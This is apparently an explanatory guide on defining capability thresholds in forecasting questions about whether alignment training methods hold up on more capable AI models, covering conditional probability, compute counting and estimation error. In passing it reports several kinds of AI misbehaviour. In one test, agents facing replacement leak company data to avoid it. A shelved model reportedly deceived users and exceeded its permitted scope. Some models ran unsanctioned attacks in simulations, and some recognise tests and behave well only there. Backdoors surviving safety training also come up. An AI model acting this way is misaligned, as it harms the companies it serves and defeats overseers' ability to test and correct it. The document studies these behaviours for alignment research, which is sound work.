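# How to define capability thresholds as conditions in forecasting questions about AI alignment

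## What a capability condition does in an alignment question

A capability condition in a forecasting question sets how capable an AI system must be before the rest of the question applies. Forecasters use these conditions to ask about systems that nobody has built yet. Such questions are common in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Researchers can test an alignment method only on existing models, but readers of the results mostly want to know whether the method will work on more capable ones.

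In *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about a "Model Spec", the text in which a developer sets out how its model should behave, before the usual fine-tuning on example conversations. In the test, each model played a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and has a chance to do harm to prevent this, for instance by leaking the company's data. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B, two mid-sized open models, each with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The experiment did not test whether a far stronger model would respond in the same way.

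Some researchers do test whether their results hold on somewhat larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). The main experiments used models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues then ran the best methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. This is real evidence of transfer, but a factor of 4.7 is small. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has more than fifty times as many parameters as the largest model in the main experiments.

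No known law predicts how alignment changes as models become more capable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, collected the reported trends with model size and found that they disagree. Backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) survived safety training best in the largest models. Training on human feedback made models below about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable but improved models of 13 and 52 billion. In one family of vision-language models, as size increased from 7 to 72 billion parameters, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7% while visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Most of these comparisons rest on two to five model sizes.

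*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that large sudden jumps in capability are unlikely. The counter-argument it finds most compelling concerns threshold effects. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, began to beat plain prompting only past a certain scale. The paper replies that performance with chain-of-thought still rose smoothly. But even if capability grows smoothly, an alignment method may not keep pace with it, and Canale's mixed trends give little reason to assume it will. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and a conditional question has them state that judgement as a number that someone can later check.

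### Conditional pairs

A conditional question asks for the probability of an outcome given that some condition holds. In February 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus introduced a format for this called "conditional pairs", which joins two yes-or-no questions (Metaculus, 2023). Metaculus calls the condition the parent and the outcome question the child. Forecasters give the child two probabilities, one if the parent resolves Yes and one if it resolves No. A question resolves when it is settled under its resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as Yes and as No.

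In the launch example, the parent question was whether Bing would reach 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child question was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion. The Metaculus community put the chance of that fall at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not. When the parent resolves, Metaculus scores only the branch that occurred, so if Bing falls short, the 56% is dropped and the 44% is scored like any other forecast on a yes-or-no question. In May 2023 Metaculus extended the format to child questions with numeric or date answers, but the parent must still be binary. A capability condition in this format therefore has to resolve Yes or No, even if the capability itself develops gradually.

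The arithmetic is the standard definition of conditional probability:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Let A be "some model reaches level X before the deadline" and B be "the method works on that model". A forecaster gives A a 60% chance and gives A and B together a 24% chance. Then P(B | A) = 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40. Out of 100 imagined futures, 40 have no such model and are excluded. The method works in 24 of the remaining 60.

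Drafters can easily miss this point. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Forecasting Research Institute, contains 75 forecasting questions based on interviews with 21 AI experts and 3 highly skilled generalist forecasters. One interviewee suggested that when the world spends $1 trillion on compute for machine learning, more than 80% of that spending will be in the United States or Europe. The written question resolves Yes if that happens, but also if yearly spending has not passed $1 trillion by 2050. An alignment question built the same way, with the numbers above, would have a probability of 64% (24 + 40) instead of 40%. Anyone who read the 64% as confidence in the method would be misled, because 40 of those 64 percentage points come from futures in which nobody builds the model.

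A conditional probability does not isolate a cause either. If some model reaches X before the deadline, progress has been fast, and safety work may have had more money and may have had less time. The 40% averages over all these possibilities. Metaculus recommends pairing events when one leads to the other, and also when a common factor drives both. McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict their questions to causal links.

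### The running example

Here is a draft question of the kind at issue, the running example from here on:

> If a model reaches level X before 1 January 2029, will alignment-training method M still cut the rate of a named misbehaviour by at least half on that model?

Everything before the comma is the capability condition, and the rest is the outcome question. M could be model spec midtraining or the approach in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic data to the existing training mix and needs no new algorithm. The misbehaviour could be any of the ten that Chen and colleagues studied.

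The outcome "at least half" is Yes when (r₀ − r) / r₀ is 0.5 or more, where r₀ is the rate of misbehaviour without M and r is the rate with it. Li and colleagues report cuts of 93% and 87%, which both meet this condition. Their comparison method, which fine-tunes the model on conversations that include written-out reasoning, brought the rates down to 48% on Qwen2.5-32B and 14% on Qwen3-32B, cuts of 29% and 74%. With that method as M, the outcome question would resolve No on the first model and Yes on the second. Both models have 32 billion parameters, so a level X defined by parameter count would not separate them.

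The words "on that model" also distinguish this question from the Bing pair, where there was something to forecast in both branches. If no model reaches X, there is nothing to try M on, so the platform voids (or "annuls") the question, closing it without an answer and scoring nobody.

### Trigger, clause and scale index

In the running example, the capability condition is a trigger, so no outcome counts until a model reaches X. Some AI developers have adopted safety policies with the same structure, which *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes as "if-then commitments". The developer names a dangerous capability in advance, along with the measures it will take once a model has it, and doesn't need to predict when that will be. A trigger similarly lets a forecaster judge that M will probably fail at level X without a firm view on when a model will reach X, although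 timing still matters somewhat because of the 2029 deadline. If a model meets the trigger without the ability the question writer had in mind, forecasters who reasoned about a much stronger system will be scored on a weaker one.

A capability condition can also be one clause in a compound criterion. One of the questions from McCaslin and colleagues concerns aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for a system with broad, roughly human-level abilities). It looks for a single system that meets four requirements by 2070:

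- at least 75% accuracy on every task, and 90% on average, in a question-answering test of 57 tasks;
- at least 90% on the interview-level problems of APPS, a programming benchmark;
- good results on the leading alignment tests, in the judgement of an expert panel;
- a survey in which the median leading safety researcher is at least 75% confident that the system is truly and not just deceptively aligned, and in which few respondents doubt it.

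The test scores are capability clauses, and the panel and the survey deal with alignment. The question resolves Yes if no system meets all four clauses, so a Yes could mean that capable systems exist and experts distrust them, or that capability stalled. A forecast on this question doesn't measure how likely alignment is given capability, which is what someone evaluating a method needs to know.

With a scale index, the question compares models of different sizes and sets no absolute capability level. Another question in the same set compares the largest publicly released model of 2030, by parameter count, with the most similar model of a tenth its size or less. It resolves Yes if the larger one does worse by three standard deviations on an alignment benchmark that experts choose. Canale expresses the general idea as B = aN^α, where B is the effort it takes to bring a model to a fixed safety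 target and N is capability (parameter count, training compute or a test score). If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than N. For risky stated dispositions on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale measured α at 0.48, so a model ten times as large needs about three times the corrective training compute. For sycophancy the estimate was 0.89, too uncertain to show whether α is above or below 1. The local slopes also rose towards 1 at the larger sizes, so a line fitted to the small models may underestimate the effort that large ones need.

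An index question can resolve on any suitable pair of models, so forecasters don't have to wait for some distant X. But it doesn't measure particular abilities. If the worry is that M will stop working once a model can recognise a test and behave well only there, a ratio of ten is weak evidence of whether the larger model has that ability.

### What every condition must fix

McCaslin and colleagues call the work of turning an idea into a resolvable question "operationalization". One way to check the result is the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit to the forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether its criteria came true. The guidelines give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as one example of a question that fails. The phrase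 "if a model reaches level X" also fails until the drafter has settled six things.

- Which system. Any model or only a publicly released one, and, if several qualify, the first or the best. The drafter also has to say which harness counts, meaning the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, memory handling and limits on attempts.
- Which measure. This is the quantity on which the threshold sits. *Best practices for question writing* gives "AGI" as an example of a term with too many meanings to use here.
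- Which threshold, with its unit, and whether a result exactly on the line is enough.
- Who measures: the developer, an outside laboratory or a panel.
- By what date. Metaculus wants dates written in full with a time zone. For a capability condition the drafter must add whether the date applies to the model's release, to the test or to the publication of the result, because months can lie between them.
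- What happens if the measurement is missing. A fallback rule settles in advance what follows if the measure changes, disappears or never gets published. Two existing platform questions that McCaslin and colleagues reproduce have one. A question on human-machine parity resolves as ambiguous if nobody runs the test it describes, and a question on robot football is annulled if the organisation behind the RoboCup ceases to exist without a clear successor.

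The outcome question needs the same care. Someone has to apply M to the model that reached X, and if the developer keeps the weights private, only the developer or a partner it trusts can do this. The platform will not run the experiment. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

### The four usual measures

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a model's training run. One question from McCaslin and colleagues sets its threshold at 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems are so close to the maximum score that it can no longer be used to distinguish them. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.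 A declared level is a category that a developer assigns to its own model under its safety framework, such as Anthropic's "AI R&D-4". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites 2025 wording in which that level meant the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Drafters can also use an index that combines many benchmarks on one scale.

Scores and time horizons depend on inference-time compute as well as on the trained model. Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, for example for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. The same model can miss X with a small compute budget and reach it with a large one, so a condition that names the model but not the budget doesn't fully specify the system it applies to.

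## Choosing a condition that fits the alignment claim

Before choosing the number in a capability condition, a drafter has to decide which change in newer models could make method M fail. A newer model may work alone for longer, recognise when it is being tested, or have gone through more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Any of these changes could break M, and they need not happen together, so the condition should use the measure closest to the suspected cause.

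### Why the method might fail

Li and colleagues tested an email agent on a single temptation, but a model that works alone for a day may take hundreds of steps and could lapse at any of them. If the chance of a lapse at each step is p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose M lowers p from 0.25% to 0.1%. On a 10-step task, the chance of a lapse falls from 2.5% to 1.0%, a cut of 60%. On a 500-step task, it falls from 71% to 39%, a cut of 45%, so the running example would resolve No even though M lowers p by the same amount in both tasks.

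Time horizon is the closest of the usual measures to this worry. The outcome test then has to consist of long tasks too, because a question that requires a long time horizon but measures misbehaviour in a brief email scene doesn't test the model on the capability it requires.

None of the four usual measures closely tracks a model's ability to recognise a test. A direct measure would be how accurately the model can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. A condition based on this ability undermines the outcome question, since a model that meets it may behave well in the test of M because it recognises the test. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran simulated cyber-attack scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced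 some of the model's behaviour. The drafter would have to measure the outcome in real use, or in tests that the model demonstrably fails to recognise.

Further reinforcement learning might overwrite what a model learned through M. The suspected cause is then the amount of training, so compute is a good measure, provided the condition counts only the FLOP spent on reinforcement learning after M. A total for the whole training run would also include everything before that. A drafter who expects alignment to get harder but suspects no particular cause can use a broad benchmark or a combined index, though these are less closely tied to the claim.

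### When the condition misfires

Even a well-chosen measure only stands in for the capability. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a test result in a form that simplifies to

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where θ is the model's underlying ability, h is the benchmark in a particular version, p is the prompting or agent set-up, r is the inference-time compute, j is the judge or scoring procedure and ε is error. A condition sets its threshold on Y, while the drafter cares about θ. A generous compute budget or a lenient judge can lift Y over the line with θ still below it. The condition then misfires: a model meets it without the intended capability.

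The effect on the forecast is easy to work out. Keep A (some model reaches X in time) and B (the method works on it) from the earlier calculation, and let C mean that the model has the capability the drafter had in mind. Suppose M has a 30% chance of working where C is present and an 80% chance where it is absent, and that 70% of the models that meet the condition have C. Then

P(B | A) = 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45

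A reader who takes the question at face value will think M has a 45% chance of working against the dangerous capability, when the forecaster's estimate is 30%. A Yes resolution can also mislead, because 24 of the 45 percentage points for Yes come from models that lack the capability. A Yes is therefore slightly more likely to come from one of those models than from M working against the capability.

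The forecast also depends on how well the forecaster thinks the measure tracks C, which isn't part of the question. Given the same beliefs about M, a forecaster who thinks 90% of the models that meet the condition have C would answer 35%, while one who thinks only half do would answer 55%. One remedy is to add a companion question on whether a named panel will judge that the model that reaches X has the intended ability.

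The sum assumes that once we know whether the model has C, knowing that it met the condition gives no further information about M. In symbols, P(B | A, C) = P(B | C), and likewise when C is absent. This independence assumption will often be somewhat wrong. Models that reach X without the full capability are probably near misses, and M may do worse on them than on an ordinary weak model. If the probability for those cases is 60% instead of 80%, the forecast drops to 39%. A developer that trained hard for the benchmark may also have used the kind of reinforcement learning that damages M.

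### What else the condition selects

Even a condition that measured capability perfectly would also select for other facts about the future. A compute threshold is met only if somebody has spent enough to train a very large model, most likely a rich developer with its own safety staff. A smaller developer may reach a benchmark threshold with a cheaper model, at a different date. A condition that a developer declares a capability level requires a developer with a safety framework.

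Suppose M works half the time at developers with large safety teams and a fifth of the time elsewhere, regardless of the model's capability. If 90% of the models that meet a compute condition come from developers with large safety teams, P(B | A) is 0.47. If only 50% of the models that meet a benchmark condition come from those developers, P(B | A) is 0.35. The 12-percentage-point difference is due entirely to who trained the models. It does not show that M works better with large training runs than with high test scores, or that a developer would improve M's chances by training a larger model.

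This matters because readers want conditional forecasts for decisions. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted under human direction and review, recommends conditional questions because a probability alone tells a decision-maker little about whether an action would change it. But a conditional probability shows this only if the condition and the outcome share no common cause, or if the forecaster has adjusted for it. In the running example, only the outcome question makes a causal comparison, between the model with M and the model without it. If the test is fair, a Yes shows that M reduced misbehaviour on that model, but not what M would have done at another developer or two years earlier.

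### Setting the level

If almost no forecaster expects a model to reach X, the platform will probably void the question, so forecasters have little reason to think hard about it. If nearly everyone expects it, the condition excludes almost nothing, so the conditional forecast is close to the unconditional one. *Best practices for question writing* calls this fault "failed parameter tuning", and one of its examples is a question on whether global investment in AI research and development will stay below $100 trillion.

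Value of information makes the trade-off precise. It measures how far the answer to one question should move a forecast of another, on average, before anyone knows the answer. McCaslin and colleagues call the second question the "ultimate question", U. They measure each move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and weight the two possible answers by their likelihood:

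VOI = P(A) · KL(P(U|A) ‖ P(U)) + P(not A) · KL(P(U|not A) ‖ P(U))

For a yes-or-no question, KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Dividing VOI by its maximum, the entropy of U, gives the share of the uncertainty about U that the answer removes on average.

To apply this to a capability condition, let U be "M at least halves the misbehaviour on the most capable model released before 2029", and suppose U has a 40% chance if some model reaches X and an 80% chance if none does. The result then depends on how likely a model is to reach X:

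| Chance that a model reaches X | Forecast for U beforehand | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 12.8% |
| 98% | 41% | 1.0% |

The best X is sometimes one with less than a 50% chance of being reached. A higher X will usually lower M's chances further, and this larger update can make up for the condition being less likely. McCaslin and colleagues asked their interviewees for events with at least a 10% chance, which is a sensible floor here too. The deadline also affects the odds, and if X already matches the alignment claim, moving the deadline may be better than moving X. Any such tuning goes out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and a question with a 2029 deadline has to stay uncertain for longer than that. Asking the same question at two or three levels of X gives some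 protection against this and also shows at what level forecasters expect M to fail.

The Conditional Trees study tested value of information with 75 questions based on 24 interviews, which took place between May 2022 and October 2023 and lasted about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and named events that would substantially change their estimates. The writing team checked each question for hypothetical cases in which it would wrongly resolve Yes or No, and adjusted thresholds that made the answer too predictable.

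Eight superforecasters, generalists with strong records of accuracy, first spent about a minute judging each question. The researchers then compared 13 of the interview-based questions with 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, asking for about 20 minutes' thought on each. Among questions resolving in 2030, the interview-based ones were on average nine times as informative about extinction risk (p = .025). For 2050–2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

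The result only weakly supports careful question design. Popular questions are a weak comparison, since platforms do not select them for what they reveal about another outcome. Most of the 13 had passed a filter that relied partly on snap judgements by the same eight people, and a single strong opinion could dominate an average. The scores measure how much forecasters expected to change their minds, and no question had yet resolved to show whether they would. Many forecasters at first gave conditional probabilities that contradicted their own overall estimates. The study also tested the whole procedure at once, including the interviews and filtering, so we can't tell from it how much adjusting the thresholds contributed.

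The same question can also reduce uncertainty much more for some readers than for others. The question about aligned AGI removed 14.7% of the uncertainty for experts worried about AI risk and 0.4% for the more sceptical superforecasters. Those figures are rough because only six experts answered, but a drafter should still decide whose uncertainty the question is meant to reduce.

### Will anyone publish the measurement?

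Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from public records but ended up auditing those records instead. The audit covers 62 selected systems up to 12 August 2026, 35 of them open-weight (anyone can download the trained parameters) and 27 closed. For each system, Costa looked for an estimate of training compute, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI, and a 50% time horizon from METR, the independent evaluator behind that measure.

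Costa found compute figures for all 35 open-weight systems but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. The 19 closed systems without one include every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Time horizons are available for 26 systems, all of them closed. Only seven systems have both a compute figure and a time horizon.

In the running example, a FLOP threshold might be impossible to check because the models it was meant to catch have no published FLOP figure. A threshold on METR's time horizon would in practice restrict the question to closed models. A condition that requires both, say 10²⁷ FLOP and a horizon of 40 hours, needs a model with both figures, and few models in Costa's sample have them. Relying on METR alone is also risky, because METR has already changed its task suite once and there is no second source. Its current time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in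 the audit, or 73%.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the sample partly for the records that the planned analysis needed. Costa calls it "an audit sample, not a census", so the 19 out of 27 closed models without a compute figure are not an estimate of the share among all closed models. Drafters can still use the finding that the gaps follow developers' disclosure habits and that more models of the same kind will not fill them. A drafter can run a similar check in an hour by taking the last five models that should have counted under the condition and trying to resolve it for each from public sources. If three of the five can't be resolved, the measure is wrong for the question, even if it fits the alignment claim well.

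### Access to the model

Somebody must also be able to test the alignment claim on the model that meets the condition. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the release in late September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays an account that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes pressed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. These faults may have been connected to its strengths. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing one. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within permitted scope.

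If GPT-6.1 Astra had been the first model to reach X, a condition that counts any model would have activated the question because of a system the public could not use. Outsiders had few details even of the evidence against it. Jain said that it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the original report did not name the evaluations.

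A condition that counts only released models would exclude GPT-6.1 Astra. The next candidate would be GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Counting only released models creates a bias, because a developer that holds back badly behaved models removes failures from the count. Suppose ten models trained with M reach X, and M works on four of them. If developers shelve three of the six failures, M's apparent success rate rises from 40% to 57% (four of seven).

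Outside testers sometimes get access to a model before its public release, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, according to Eastern Eye. But M is a training method, so testing it requires permission to retrain the model, not just to query it. Model spec midtraining takes place before the usual fine-tuning, so a finished model is past the stage at which M applies. Someone would have to go back to an earlier saved version, apply M and repeat the rest of the training. Strictly speaking, the result is a second model, so "on that model" should become something like "on a model trained from the same base with otherwise the same procedure", and the question should state whether this second model must also reach X.

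If no developer is likely to run that experiment and publish the results, the drafter can restrict the condition to the first open-weight model that reaches X. Outsiders could then attempt the test, though they might have to wait longer for a model and would still need a version saved before fine-tuning. The drafter could instead ask about an alignment method that developers already use and publish comparisons on. This avoids the retraining problem, but the question could then be resolved only from the developer's own results.

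The question also needs to name the test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, completing an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3%. Both results can be right because the scenarios differ. A question about "exceeding authorised scope" that names neither test could therefore resolve either way.

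OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra shows another gap in the running example. If r₀, the rate without M, is 0%, the fraction (r₀ − r) / r₀ is undefined. The outcome question should require a minimum rate without M, perhaps 5%, and specify what happens if the model's rate is lower.

### Common drafting faults

*Best practices for question writing* lists recurring faults in technical forecasting questions, and four of them apply directly to capability conditions. One is ambiguity, where a term has several meanings. For example, "If AI reaches human level" can be read in ways that put the forecast dates decades apart. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

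An underspecified condition has clear terms but does not cover every case that might arise. For example, "A model scores at least 80% on benchmark Y" does not specify which result counts if the developer reports 82% and an outside laboratory measures 77%.

A question resolves spuriously when something meets the wording of its condition but not the intent. For example, a video generator trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would meet a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP meant for general-purpose language models, even though nobody could run the email-agent test on it.

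Trivial pathways are harder to spot, because the condition may resolve exactly as written even though most of the uncertainty comes from something other than the capability. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question about how efficiently the best AI player of the video game Dota 2 will learn, which forecasters could answer by guessing whether OpenAI would build a new one. "METR publishes a time horizon of at least 40 hours before 1 January 2029" has the same weakness, since it can resolve No because METR has no access to the best model or no tasks long enough to test it. A drafter can look for such pathways by asking what a well-informed forecaster would research first. If the answer is METR's publication plans, the condition needs a second way to resolve.

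## Training compute as a condition

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before the run starts, because the developer has to reserve the chips. A condition on training compute can therefore resolve before an evaluator such as METR gets access to the model and publishes a result. Compute is also harder to game than a benchmark score, because training on similar questions raises the score, while only more computation raises an accurately reported FLOP count. A FLOP count also has no maximum, so it can't saturate.

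Regulators favour compute for similar reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as quantifiable and as detectable, because large runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power. But Ansari also finds that regulators rely on figures that developers report and have no independent technical way to check them. Forecasting questions have the same weakness, and many also don't specify what the figure should include.

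### Two ways to count FLOP

When a model's size and the amount of its training data are known, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed in training, with repeated passes over the same data counted each time. For each token, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. "Active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for any given token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, includes only the experts in use.

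The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch puts it at around 30–50% for large runs. Because Epoch usually has to assume a value for utilisation, it prefers the first method when it has enough information.

Estimates of training compute based on hardware can span a wide range, as they do for GPT-6 Astra. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives the duration as 90 to 120 days, without a source. If each chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly the rating of that generation, then 100,000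 chips perform 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation, or 1.3 × 10²⁷ in 120 days at 50%. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the peak speed doubles and so do both figures. Epoch doesn't adjust for number format, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

A threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP falls inside the 16-bit range. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts the model's training at almost 10²⁷ operations and describes its figures as estimates, because the large companies give no details. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes the same figure from a New York Times article, so the two reports may not be independent.

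### What the total includes

Suppose a model has 2 × 10¹² active parameters and its developer trains it on 7 × 10¹³ tokens. The formula gives 6 × 2 × 10¹² × 7 × 10¹³ = 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer then uses another 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.04 × 10²⁷. If X is 10²⁷ FLOP, the model meets the condition only if reinforcement learning counts toward training compute.

Even "include reinforcement learning" is too imprecise, because it doesn't specify whether to count the compute used to write attempts. In this training, the model writes attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters based on the scores. Writing an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes another 6. If the model learns from every token it writes, three quarters of the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is used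 for learning. Counting the learning but not the writing gives 8.4 × 10²⁶ + 1.5 × 10²⁶ = 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just short of the threshold.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers in Europe need counting rules too. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with an annex on what to count and how to estimate it. These guidelines and Epoch's database differ on several of the items that a forecasting question has to settle:

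- **Reinforcement learning.** The EU total includes fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Epoch records fine-tuning in a separate column, and its definition covers the clear use of a pretrained model in a distinct phase of training. Reinforcement learning could fit that description, so a question that relies on Epoch's main column should specify whether to add the other one.
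- **Synthetic data.** The EU total includes the compute used to generate training data. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects that much of the generated data never reaches the final training set. The amounts can be modest: a model with 2 × 10¹² active parameters uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to write 10¹³ tokens. They become large if the rule also includes the training of the model that wrote the data.
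- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Under the EU guidelines the student's total includes the teacher's compute, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. A student trained with 10²⁶ FLOP from the teacher in the example above would come to 1.14 × 10²⁷ and meet the condition.
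- **Reused base models.** Epoch includes the base model's compute. A base trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore cross the line after two updates of 6 × 10²⁵ each, although neither update is a large step. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) rules this out for that model, which is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one.
- **Failed runs and experiments.** Estimates usually cover only the final training run. An estimate from chip-hours may still include work that the developer threw away after a crash, while 6 × N × D leaves it out.

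Which training compute to count depends on why method M might fail. If the worry is that M won't work in a model with strong abilities, it makes sense to count the teacher's compute, because the student may have inherited those abilities. If the worry is that heavy reinforcement learning undoes the effects of M, the teacher's compute is irrelevant.

A forecasting question could count an updated model as new if the update used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model may become responsible for it as a provider if the modification exceeds this threshold.

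A counting rule works only if the source of the figure follows it. A developer can apply any rule to its own logs, though it may not want to. Epoch uses its own conventions, so a question writer who relies on its estimates has to accept those conventions or explain how to correct for them.

### The effect of estimation error

Suppose the best estimate for a model is 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the error is normally distributed in log₁₀ terms, and its standard deviation is 0.2, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. The chance that the true figure exceeds 10²⁷ is

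P(C > 10²⁷) = 1 − Φ((27 − 26.903) / 0.2) = 1 − Φ(0.48) ≈ 31%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A question that resolves on the estimate would resolve No, with almost one chance in three that the model had in fact passed the threshold.

An error of 0.2 is optimistic. Epoch gives each entry a confidence rating with a 90% range: a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". With the ratings converted into standard deviations, the chance that the true figure exceeds 10²⁷ is:

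| 90% range around the estimate | Estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimate of 8 × 10²⁶ | Estimate of 2 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2.1 (standard deviation 0.2) | 7% | 31% | 93% |
| Factor of 3 ("Confident") | 15% | 37% | 85% |
| Factor of 10 ("Likely") | 31% | 44% | 69% |
| Factor of 31 ("Speculative") | 37% | 46% | 63% |

A question writer who wants to be 90% sure that a model used at least 10²⁷ FLOP would need a "Confident" estimate of about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP or a "Speculative" estimate of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

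Conditions that are met by the first model estimated to be above the threshold make this worse, because they select for overestimates. If five models each used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and their estimates had independent errors of the "Confident" size, each would have a 22% chance of an estimate above 10²⁷, and the chance that at least one did would be 71%. The condition would probably be met even though no model had reached the threshold. The real effect is smaller because errors are partly shared, since the same organisation makes the same assumptions about several models.

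Some compute estimates are derived from benchmark scores. When a developer discloses very little, Epoch AI may fit curves of benchmark score against training compute for models whose compute is known, then use them to estimate the new model's compute from its scores. In its search for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch picked candidates partly by looking for scores at least as high as those of models known to exceed that threshold. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in a database, but in a forecasting question it turns the compute condition into a benchmark condition, and a developer that prepares for the tests can raise its own compute estimate. Epoch's database has a field for the estimation method, so a question can exclude these entries.

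### A question about 10²⁷ FLOP, clause by clause

On 17 September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question on whether anyone would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. It has separate answers for American and non-American organisations, and both can resolve Yes.

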